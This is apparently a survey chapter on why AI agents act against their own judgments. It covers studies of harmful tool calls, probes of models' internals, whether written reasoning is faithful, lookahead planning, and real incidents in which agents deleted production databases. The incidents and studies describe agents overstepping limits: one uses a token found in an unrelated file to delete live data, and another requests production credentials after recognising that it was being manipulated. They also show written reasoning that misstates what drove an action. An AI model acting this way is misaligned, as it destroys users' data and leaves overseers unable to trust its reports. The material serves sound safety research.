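Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 office tasks in which two facts, each harmless alone, combine into a danger. In one task, an email asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. According to one page, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. According to another, the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. Each task also has a harmless version, in this case with the tub at 32 °C. In another version, the user's instruction states the danger in one sentence. A run counts as harmful if the server's log shows that the agent confirmed the dangerous booking.

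| | Harmful action, danger only on screen | Harmful action, user states the danger | Harmless twin completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high effort | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high effort | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 1017 build, high effort | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K3, maximum effort | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
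| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0% | 0% | 78.4% |

Excluding the proprietary models, for which Zhou and colleagues give no figure, the general-purpose models opened the page with the decisive evidence in at least 99.3% of runs. Zhou and colleagues also showed some of the reasoning models all of a task's pages and asked whether to proceed. The models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the dangerous bookings and only 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. Yet when acting, the same models carried out 18% to 51% of the dangerous bookings, and they had answered "stop" for more than four fifths of the ones they carried out.

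That question is easier than the task because it presents all the pages together. While acting, an agent kept only the two previous screenshots and none of its earlier reasoning, so it could lose a fact from the email before it confirmed the booking. Zhou and colleagues paused DeepSeek's runs just before the last click and asked whether to go ahead. The model answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of dangerous cases when the fact about the guest was in the record on the screen, but in only 2% to 14% when it had been in the email. Many of these agents were therefore not acting against a judgment they still held. The user's warning may also have worked so well partly because it stayed in the prompt throughout.

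In 81% to 87% of the 1017 build's harmful runs at its default effort, the model wrote down the conflict before confirming. In one, it wrote that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, then booked the scan. But across all its dangerous tasks, the same build stopped to ask in 52% and made the harmful booking in about 15%. Nearly all the runs that stopped had also stated the conflict, so by a rough estimate the agent held back about four times in five after writing down the danger. The other DeepSeek build, at high effort, held back about half the time after doing so.

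Claude Opus 5.5 never made a dangerous booking, but it also stopped in 21% of the matching harmless cases. GPT-6.1-sol at low effort came closer to avoiding the dangerous bookings while still completing the harmless ones.

### Changing the judgment without changing the choice

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked inside three open models to find out why a model's actions can differ from its judgments. They used probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the numbers inside a network. An intervention changes those numbers while the model runs, to see whether the output changes too. They needed both because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

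In their scenarios, a model works with code, data or access rights, and one available tool call is possible but against a stated policy. One prompt asks the model to answer ALLOW or BLOCK. Another gives it the same scenario and asks it to choose a tool call. Chen and colleagues measured the two leanings as

$$m_J = \log p(\text{ALLOW}) - \log p(\text{BLOCK}), \qquad m_A = \ell(a^*) - \log \sum_{a \neq a^*} e^{\ell(a)},$$

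where $a^*$ is the forbidden call and $\ell(a)$ is the average log-probability per token of call $a$. A high $m_J$ means that the model judges the call acceptable, and a high $m_A$ means that it prefers to make it. In 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred it in 16, Mistral Small 3.2 in 35 and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

Much of the information behind the judgment is clearly still there when the model chooses a call, which counts against lost information as the explanation. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the network's activity during the judgment and applied it unchanged during the choice. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random forbidden case above a random permitted one, so guessing would give 0.5. Its best scores were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. These scores are somewhat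 inflated because each is the best result from many layers of the network.

They then looked for one change to the network's activity that would push the judgment towards BLOCK, and another that would push the choice away from the forbidden call. When they applied the first change while the model was choosing, it had only 2.1% as much effect on the choice as the second in Qwen, 3.6% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral. In Gemma, the effect was in the wrong direction.

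This comparison is a little unfair, because Chen and colleagues built the action change specifically to affect the choice. A random change of the same size is a better benchmark, and they used one in a version where the text contains the judgment BLOCK followed by a request for the final action. Strengthening the internal judgment moved the later choice no more than the random change did, within the margin of error.

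Writing BLOCK instead of ALLOW in the prompt lowered $m_A$ by 0.10 to 0.15, whereas strengthening the internal judgment changed it by less than 0.002. A judgment seems to influence these models mainly once it is in the text, where they can process it like any other input. Having an agent write its verdict immediately before it acts may therefore help, even if training it to recognise danger better would do little.

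The three models have 24 to 32 billion parameters, and the strongest agents may work differently. The experiment measured preferences among listed calls, not calls that an agent made, and each intervention changed the network at a single point. The models also only had to recognize that an action broke a stated rule. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether predicting an outcome, such as that deleting `/srv/reports-old` will stop the invoicing service, has more influence on the choice of action.

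### When better predictions improve action

An agent that chooses its actions by predicting their results should choose better after learning to predict better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They used reinforcement learning to train three copies of the model to predict what they would observe after an action. Two copies got a higher reward the closer their prediction came to a target, which was the true result for one copy and a real observation from an unrelated step for the other. The third copy's rewards were decided by coin toss. Each copy then attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, 64 times per task.

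| | Untrained | True results | Wrong results | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 45.8% | 57.0% | 27.3% | 52.8% |
| *With a list of possible actions* | | | | |
| Success per attempt | 11.5% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 56.2% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| *Without a list* | | | | |
| Success per attempt | 0.02% | 9.0% | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 1.1% | 52.9% | 70.8% | 74.1% |

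When the prompt listed the possible actions, the copy of the model trained on true results had the highest success rate per attempt. But it was less than 3 points ahead of the copy trained on wrong results, which predicted correctly half as often. When the model had to come up with its own actions, the copy trained on true results did worst of the three. The pattern was similar in a set of science experiments. Training on true results raised correct predictions to 71.7%, compared with 10.1% for training on wrong results, but the success rates per attempt were 1.7% and 1.1%.

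Most of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than knowing what actions do. Che and colleagues found that all three kinds of training made the model compare more actions and repeat itself less. With the list, the untrained model spent about 25% of its steps in loops, while the trained copies spent 2% to 3%. In one run, the copy trained on wrong results predicted that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work and considered the stove, but it completed the task because it ignored its prediction and used the microwave.

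Some of the other gains from training on predictions, such as those Zhang, Chen and colleagues found, may therefore also be side effects of the extra training. Predictions may matter more in other settings. Che and colleagues cite an experiment with Rubik's cubes by Prakhar Gupta and colleagues (2025), in which models that represented the cube's state more accurately gained more from later training. Che and colleagues' own experiments used only small models from one family. They also measured completed tasks, not damage, and in ALFWorld a wrong prediction usually only wastes a step.

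### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Most models are trained to refuse harmful requests, another kind of judgment that ought to carry over to actions. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models harmful requests in ordinary chat and then matching requests with tools available, such as one for changing a student's grade. Of the requests each model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe tool call was 10% for Command R 7B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 29% for Mistral 7B and 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure is not evidence of good judgment. The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from the wording.

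Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, but mostly because the models then called no tool at all. At least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. The pattern therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than which action it picks.

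*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found this weakness in both open and proprietary models, which refused fewer harmful requests involving images when they used tools. It suggests that the original request becomes less prominent as tool output accumulates. Repeating the request just before the final response restored some of the refusals. Agents in the hot tub tasks similarly often lost track of a fact they had read several screens earlier.

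In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) checked whether models refused a request and made a forbidden tool call in the same run, mostly using prompts designed to get around safety training. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs that ended with a refusal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 7%. The study counted refusals only in the final message, so some models may have made the call before refusing. Claude did better overall largely because it called tools less often. With neutral instructions, the six models avoided forbidden calls in 21% to 80% of all runs, but in only 11% to 24% of the runs where they used a tool.

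A model can recognize a problem and still find a reason to act, as Claude did in one of its failures. Claude wrote that the prompt was an attempt to manipulate it and that it should not help bypass security. It then decided to use the tools anyway and "let the access controls handle" whether the user had permission, and requested four production credentials. The software blocked the requests in that run, but other runs had no such block.

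These results are for older models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol did much better in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, though those tests involved accidental harm, not requests from people trying to cause harm.

### What written reasoning leaves out

The reasoning that a reasoning model writes out may omit what most influenced its decision. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models used hints to reach their answers but mentioned the hints in fewer than 20% of cases. Likewise, an agent could delete a directory because the user seemed impatient, but mention only disk space in its reasoning.

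The reasoning can also come after the decision, even though it appears before the action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two small models would call a tool, using the models' internal activity before they wrote any reasoning. The probes scored above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test. This alone doesn't prove that the models had already decided, because the prompt often makes it plain whether a suitable tool exists, and the probes may have detected that instead.

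Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity to make a tool call more or less likely. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions when the models reasoned first. An unrelated change of similar size reversed none. In one case, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play the song. After the change, it reasoned that because the user wanted music and the tool controlled volume, the right response was to set the volume to 100. Somebody reading this would see a poor argument but couldn't tell that it wasn't the cause of the call.

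Good results don't show that the reasoning is valid either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to mathematics problems often follow invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. There may also be less reasoning to read in future, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in 2026 that text-based reasoning may not last as systems develop.

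### Testing whether reasoning changes the action

Written reasoning may still contribute to a decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene, and found that its decision apparently formed during the reasoning. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could predict its decision almost perfectly at the prompt stage, with a score of 0.997. When the model reasoned first, the probe did barely better than a prediction from the text alone until near the end, when its score rose to 0.976.

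The most direct test is to replace the model's reasoning $z$ with other reasoning $z'$. The effect on an action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$\Delta = p(a \mid h, z) - p(a \mid h, z').$$

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested gpt-oss-20b on finding its way through a small grid with a locked door. They paired the description of one situation with reasoning the model had written in another. The model then gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had made in the situation described. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct nearly always changed its preference when it was less than 95% confident, and did so in 62.5% of cases when it was more confident than that. A neutral sentence changed it in about 10%.

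Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose immediately. In the median case, its preference stopped changing about halfway through, so text after that point can't have changed the choice, even if it sounds careful.

These results show that reasoning can control an action, but a model that follows reasoning about a different position on the grid is ignoring the map in front of it. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) found a similar problem with 400 pairs of household actions. When the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action, the original model chose correctly only 2% of the time. After training in comparing actions, it chose correctly 51% of the time. The trained model's accuracy was 86.5% with its own written reasoning and 80.8% without any, so its reasoning helped somewhat.

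In some systems, the written reasoning has little or no effect on the action. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that replacing "grasp" with "release" in the written reasoning of a robot's control model changed the distance that the gripper moved towards the object by a tenth of a millimetre, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

A good test needs an edit with a predictable result, because almost any disruption can make a model behave differently. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) therefore counts an edit as successful only if the answer changes to a target specified in advance. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) similarly changes an intermediate result and checks whether the new value appears in the tool call. In *Project Ariadne* (2026), the agent rewrites its reasoning from the edited step onward, which gives it a chance to notice the contradiction.

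For the company's server, researchers could start from a run in which the agent writes that the invoicing service reads `billing.conf` from `/srv/reports-old` and leaves the directory alone, then change that sentence to say the service reads the file from somewhere else. If the agent now deletes the directory, the original sentence had protected it. Changing the wording about disk space instead should make no difference. The earlier tool output would still show the true path, however, so the best agent would notice the mismatch and check again before deleting anything. To find out whether an agent deserves credit for that caution, researchers would also need a run in which the tool output itself shows a different path.

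## Predicting outcomes before choosing an action

In an ordinary agent loop, a model can predict that deleting a directory will break something and then delete it anyway. Lookahead makes the choice depend on the prediction. A program collects several possible actions, gets a predicted result for each, scores the results and runs the action with the best score. A harmful predicted result then counts against an action, as long as the scoring rule treats it as harmful.

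### Deleting or archiving

The loop has five steps:

1. Propose a few candidate actions.
2. Predict the state that each one would lead to.
3. Score the predicted states.
4. Carry out the action with the best score.
5. Observe the real result and start again from there.

If $C$ is the set of candidates, the rule for the fourth step is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in C} \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid h, a)\, U(s').$$

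Here $\hat{P}$ is the predicted probability of the next state $s'$, given the history $h$ and the action $a$, and $U(s')$ is the value of that state. Unlike imitation, lookahead computes this sum, but it uses predicted probabilities instead of the true ones.

Suppose the agent on the full server can either delete `/srv/reports-old` or move it to an archive disk. The free space is worth \$50 either way, and moving costs \$10 in time and storage. If the predictor predicts no other consequences, deletion has the higher value.

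Suppose the predictor also assigns a 10% chance that a service reads its settings from a file in the directory. Either action would break that service at its next restart. Copying the file back after a move would cost \$100, while reconstructing the settings after a deletion, with invoices going unsent in the meantime, would cost \$2,000.

| | Delete | Move to archive |
|---|---|---|
| Free space | \$50 | \$50 |
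| Copying and storage | \$0 | −\$10 |
| *Value if nothing else happens* | \$50 | \$40 |
| 10% chance of a broken service | −\$200 | −\$10 |
| *Value with that effect included* | −\$150 | \$30 |

Adding one effect reverses the choice, and the 10% estimate didn't have to be accurate for that. If the probability is $p$, deletion is better only when $50 - 2000p > 40 - 100p$, which means $p$ must be below about 1 in 190. Almost any estimate would have ruled out deletion, but a predictor that omits the service is in effect using $p = 0$, which favors deletion.

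If the agent then checks and finds that the invoicing service reads `billing.conf`, $p$ becomes 1. Moving the directory now loses \$60, so leaving it alone is better. Moving everything except `billing.conf` would be better still, with a value of about \$40, but the rule can select that action only if it is among the candidates.

### A language model as the simulator

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, had one model, LLaMA-33B, do both jobs. One prompt asked it for actions, and another asked it to predict the state after each. A program then ran Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. From state $s$, the search follows the action with the highest

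$$Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $Q$ is the estimated future reward, $N(s)$ counts the visits to $s$, and $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried $a$ there. The second term is large for neglected actions, so the search doesn't settle on an early favorite. The weight $w$ sets how much this matters.

The method solved 64% of Blocksworld problems that needed two to six steps, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning failed on almost all of them. The search helped by offering the model only actions that were possible at that point and rewarding predicted states for each part of the goal they met. Current models solve much larger problems without search, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

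Websites are a more realistic test because an agent can't place an order to see what happens and then undo it. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, which predicts the next page instead. GPT-4o proposes several clicks or entries, drops the irrelevant ones and describes in words what each remaining one would change. It then grades each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages several grades for each action before choosing one. The table compares WebDreamer with an agent that acts directly and with a search that tries real actions and then reverses them.

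| | Acting directly | WebDreamer | Search with real actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of websites (VisualWebArena) | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Live websites (Online-Mind2Web) | 26.0% | 37.0% | not feasible |
| Live websites (Mind2Web-Live) | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |
| Time per shopping task | 88 seconds | 179 seconds | 786 seconds |

The live tests had only about 100 tasks each, so the five-point gain in the third row is weak evidence by itself. But the predictions do seem to matter. Most of the gain disappeared when Gu and colleagues had the model grade the proposed actions without imagining their results. The quality of the predictions also mattered. When a small untrained model made them, success on the copied websites was 17.2%, slightly worse than acting directly. Training the same model on 3.1 million web interactions raised success to 21.9%.

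*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured how much perfect predictions would help GPT-4o choose actions. The model was given ten candidate actions, one of them correct. It picked the correct one 53% of the time when it saw only the current page. When it also saw the page that each action would really lead to, it picked correctly 73% of the time, so it still chose wrongly in more than a quarter of cases.

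Chae and colleagues trained a simulator that describes only what would change on a page after a click, since most of the page stays the same. STRIPS handled the frame problem in much the same way. Chae and colleagues report that search with real actions cost 6.8 times as much as their agent and took 5.3 times as long.

### Simulators that look things up

A simulator that works only from the prompt can't predict an effect that depends on a file the prompt doesn't include. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, let the simulator make up to six read-only calls to the real system before each prediction. It can also run short programs, for example to compute exactly what a document would contain after an edit. The agent carries out whole tasks in this simulation, and only the most promising run is then executed on the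 real system.

The table gives real success rates for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B when it chose among 16 simulated runs. The trained simulator is a version of the same model that the Qwen Team trained to predict environments.

| | One prediction from the prompt | Trained simulator | Simulator with lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (tau-bench) | 14.0% | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| Hardest tasks with everyday apps (AppWorld) | 6.2% | 13.2% | 33.3% |
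| Office tasks across three programs (OfficeBench) | 7.1% | 33.0% | 42.0% |

These large differences are between simulators, so they don't show how much better an agent does than one that acts without simulating first. Average success with lookups, across three models, rose from 48% with one simulated run to 67% with 16, which is a better indication of how much choosing among runs helps.

Li, Inan and colleagues also prove why it helps to look things up one at a time. Suppose the relevant fact, $\beta$ bits long, is at the end of a chain of $D$ lookups, and each lookup reveals which of $K$ items to read next. A simulator that can follow the chain needs at most $D + 1$ reads. One that must pick everything it will read in advance, and be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, needs at least

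$$\left(1 - \delta - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) K^D$$

reads. With $K = 10$, $D = 3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$, that is 4 reads against 800.

The company's server has such a chain. The list of running services includes the invoicing service, whose startup file gives the path to its settings, which are inside `/srv/reports-old`. Six reads would be plenty if the simulator checks which services are running. They would not help if the service ran on a second machine that the agent can't reach.

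### Requiring a prediction before each attempt

A developer can also build the prediction into the agent's own output. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, had a model design molecules and write down the expected properties of each one before a program measured them. The reward in training was

$$r = (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{result}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{prediction}},$$

so the model gained from good molecules and from accurate forecasts, with $\alpha$ setting the balance.

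Requiring an agent to predict outcomes before acting helped even without training. Molecules found by an agent built on Qwen3-8B with tools had a best average score of 4.07 without prediction and 4.33 with it. Training raised the score to 4.39, but that increase is within the variation between runs. In the household tasks of ALFWorld, the full method succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 30.0% for a version without prediction.

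This is not quite lookahead, because the model writes down a molecule before its forecast. The forecast can improve later attempts but can't change the one it describes, unless the model has already compared options in its reasoning. That is fine for molecules, where a bad attempt only uses up one of 3,000 measurements, but an agent that deletes a directory may not get a second attempt. It is also unclear whether the forecasts helped because they were accurate. Che and colleagues found that when an agent had a list of possible actions, rewarding wrong predictions improved it almost as much as rewarding right ones, and *WMLLM* only compares predicting with not predicting.

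*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes an agent that makes predictions from knowledge people can read. The agent starts a game without the rules, writes down what it thinks they are, and revises them every few rounds. Before each move, it uses these rules to predict the result of every available action. With a model of only 4 billion weights, it reached success rates of 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes. The same model without training won 26% of its Minesweeper games when it had the true rules. Training accounts for some of that gap, but a version that trained without writing rules hardly improved. If such an agent managed a server, an administrator could also read its rules and notice that none of them covered settings files.

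### Planners and verifiers outside the model

Any prediction a language model makes may be wrong. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* proposed that the language model suggest plans and supply rough knowledge about the domain, while separate programs check each plan against a formal description. A plan that fails goes back to the model with the reason it failed. Any plan that passes is certain to be valid according to the description, even if the model is unreliable.

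*SokoBench* (2026) gives even more of the work to other programs. People wrote and checked the rules of Sokoban in PDDL, and a reasoning model only has to translate each puzzle into a task file. A parser reports mistakes in the file, and a classical planner finds the shortest solution, so the model never predicts the effect of a push. This setup was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone.

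*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) objects that verifiers take a lot of work to build and that better prompting can match or beat them. The strongest models of 2026 support this objection, since they write long, valid plans without help. But even a model with a high success rate writes some invalid plans, and a verifier can identify them. When a plan includes an irreversible step, that check is worth the extra time if the verifier has a good description of the environment. An administrator's server rarely has one, and a verifier whose description omits `billing.conf` will approve the deletion.

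### Prediction in an abstract space

LeCun criticizes today's agents for acting without predicting the results, and he proposes a predictor that doesn't have to generate images. A model that predicts the next video frame has to get every shadow and leaf right, although most of that detail is irrelevant and some of it is unpredictable. In his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, $z$. A second network predicts the next list from the current one and the robot's action. Training compares this prediction with the encoder's output for the real next image.

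To plan, the robot gets an image of the goal, which the encoder turns into $z_g$. In the version that Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested at Meta, the planner looks for the $H$ actions whose predicted result is closest to it:

$$a^*_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \bigl\| \hat{z}_{t+H} - z_g \bigr\|_1.$$

The planner samples many sequences of actions, keeps those predicted to end nearest the goal, samples new ones close to them, and repeats. The robot carries out the first action and plans again. LeCun proposes adding guardrail costs, which penalize certain predicted states. The planner must keep these penalties low while also getting close to the goal. On a server, such a penalty might apply to any state in which a service can't start.

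The largest *RoboJEPA* model, with 8 billion weights, had no practice on the specific tasks. It grasped an object in 67% of trials and lifted one in 50%, but picked one up and placed it correctly in only 27%. π0.5, a robot model that maps instructions directly to actions, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of trials respectively. Zholus and colleagues caution that the two models had different training and different kinds of goals. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that planning always beats learned habits, since π0.5 did better at pick-and-place, which was common in its training data.

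Later work improved the results a good deal, often by changing something other than the predictor:

- *PILOT* (2026) reports that a planner working straight towards the final image completed no trials on four real tasks. With imagined images of intermediate goals, it completed 55%, although it still predicted only two steps ahead.
- In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), a robot arm completed 60 of 100 trials when it scored plans by distance to the goal. A system trained on the same data to judge how likely a plan was to fit the goal completed 85.
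- *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) reports 26 successes in 120 trials before the robot practiced and 64 afterwards. In one task a cup blocks a drawer. The basic planner opened the drawer in 3 of 20 trials, while the new one first moved the cup aside and succeeded in 12.

Better prediction and better representations help too. In simulated arm tasks, *Slot-JEPA* (2026) raised success from 35.2% to 86.1% by representing scenes as separate objects and changing the predictor. The new predictor alone accounted for 23 percentage points of the gain.

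Moving the cup first shows foresight about a precondition, which is the kind of behavior LeCun has in mind. But these tests all involve robot arms moving objects on a table. They give no reason yet to think that a JEPA system would choose safer commands on a server than a language model running the same five-step loop.

### Where lookahead goes wrong

Predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. WebDreamer did best looking one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. Gu and colleagues found that the simulator kept predicting helpful next clicks that wouldn't be available on the predicted page, so every candidate action looked promising. Zhu explains that planning again after each real observation reduces the damage from such errors. Replanning can correct a robot arm that has moved slightly too far left, but it can't restore a directory the agent deleted in its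 first step.

Choosing the action with the highest score also favors actions that the simulator overrates. Suppose $N$ candidates are equally good, and the error in each score is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of \$20. The candidate with the largest upward error wins, and its score is on average about \$11 too high with 2 candidates and \$35 too high with 16. This is harmless if the candidates really are equally good, but dangerous when one of them breaks the invoicing service and the simulator misses this, because the omission makes that action look best. The household agent that Long and colleagues tested benefited from a similar mistake when its simulator accepted a command that does nothing in reality. More search can still help. In the tests by Li, Inan and colleagues, even the weak simulator did better with 16 runs to choose from than with one (23% against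 13%), though it gained only half as much as the simulator with lookups.

Predicting outcomes also adds time and computation to each decision. WebDreamer took two to three times as long as an agent that acted directly. With five candidates at every step, looking three steps ahead takes $5 + 25 + 125 = 155$ predictions. One planning call for the robot in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* took 1.2 seconds, while the planner in *PILOT* needed about 10 seconds to reach its best performance, or 32 without a learned policy to suggest actions. A sensible agent would save a minute of lookahead for calls that change state, such as deleting a directory, and skip it for calls such as listing one.

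The most serious failure is leaving an effect out of the calculation entirely. A simulator that predicts only one step ahead will miss a restart three weeks away. JEPA's ability to ignore detail can make this worse. Zhu points out that an encoder could turn every situation into the same numbers, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless. A less extreme encoder may keep whatever is easy to predict and discard what matters for the decision, and no guardrail cost can penalize a fact the encoder has discarded.

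The scoring rule can also ignore an effect that the simulator predicted correctly, unless someone decides that the effect should count. WebDreamer's grades measure progress on the user's task. Deleting the directory and archiving it both free the disk, so both may get a 1 even if the simulator predicts that invoicing will stop.

### Looking ahead without being told to

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models test any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. The four kinds of task included Sokoban and moving objects with a robot arm. GPT-5 used the copy at least once in 21% of tasks and GPT-4o in 18%, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all tasks. Six of the nine models did worse on average when they had this option, by 4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5 gained one point overall, though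 on Frozen Lake it rose from 77% to 89%. Telling agents to simulate every action before taking it lowered average performance on all four kinds of task.

Since the simulator was accurate, the problem must have been how the agents used it. They often tested one idea to confirm it, or planned repeatedly without acting. WebDreamer avoids this because a program requires several candidate actions and picks the one with the highest score. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, a simulated result was just more text in the prompt, which the model could ignore. They suggest that agents should simulate several different options and compare them.

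These models are older, and only two of them benefited at all, including the newest, GPT-5. Current reasoning models may do more lookahead in their written reasoning. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that agents on higher effort settings can spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already have, and a larger share on retrieving and interpreting information, checking results and recovering from problems. These steps are useful, but most of them come after an action, when it may be too late to prevent a bad outcome.

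Models can simulate outcomes in writing when prediction is the task. In 129 predictions by the model in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the reasoning contained the word "Wait!" 1,347 times, typically as the model went back to correct a draft of the result. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) argues for making simulation explicit in agents, with separate steps for proposing actions, predicting their results and selecting one. In ordinary reasoning, whether any of these steps happens depends on training. Explicit predictions are also useful after the action, because the agent can compare them with the real result and notice any differences.

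Reasoning models seem most likely to skip comparing their options. In the story about framing scrolls, Claude Haiku 5.5 read the harmful photo without working out how much that would lower its chances. A program that required a number for each option before allowing either would probably have prevented that mistake.

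## Damage done by deployed agents

In 2026, agents destroyed databases and files while doing routine work. These accidents happened on live systems, so they are the most direct evidence of what agents do outside tests. They are also poorly documented, with most of the details coming from a single person who had just lost their data, and nobody repeated the task with one fact changed.

### The PocketOS database

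PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The accident happened on Friday, 24 April, and PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account of it the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. Some login details didn't match, and the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database on Railway. It needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request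 containing the token and the volume's identifier. The volume held the live production data, and Railway deleted it and its backups in nine seconds.

More than 30 hours later, the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

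The outcome was better than Crane's post suggests. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps copies at another site in case a data center fails, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The deletion was still irreversible for Crane, because only Railway could undo it and a later recovery could not give Saturday's renters their bookings on time.

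The agent most likely failed the third of the four questions by not checking the facts. Its token gave access to the whole account, so it could probably have used a read-only call to find out which environment the volume belonged to. But Crane's post quotes only the final request, and the evidence that the agent didn't check is its own later statement. If it did check and saw that the volume was in production, it failed the fourth question, which would be worse.

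The agent also had a partial warning, a rule that prohibited destructive commands in Git (a program that tracks versions of files) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so the agent could defeat the rule's purpose without breaking its wording. A list of forbidden commands, like a list of an action's effects, is complete only if somebody thinks of every case.

### A comparison that emptied a database

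In July a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The developer complained on Reddit that the agent wiped everything within ten minutes (quoted in AI Incident Database, *Incident 1676*, 2026). Antipov (2026) describes the steps in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

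The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database management tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma can use a *shadow database*, a scratch database that it empties and then rebuilds from a folder of saved instructions. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder. The reset affected all 22 tables, including those that held users, reviews and nearly 130 records of software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old folder didn't mention them.

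A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and assess the damage, and then told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The command's name suggests that it only reads, and it would have done no harm with a real scratch database. The data was lost because of what Prisma does with one of the command's arguments, so the loss was an indirect effect, like the invoicing service losing its settings. Antipov thinks the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one, in which case it failed to check a fact. But it may have known the database was live and not worked out that Prisma would empty it, a failure on the second question that would have produced the same command.

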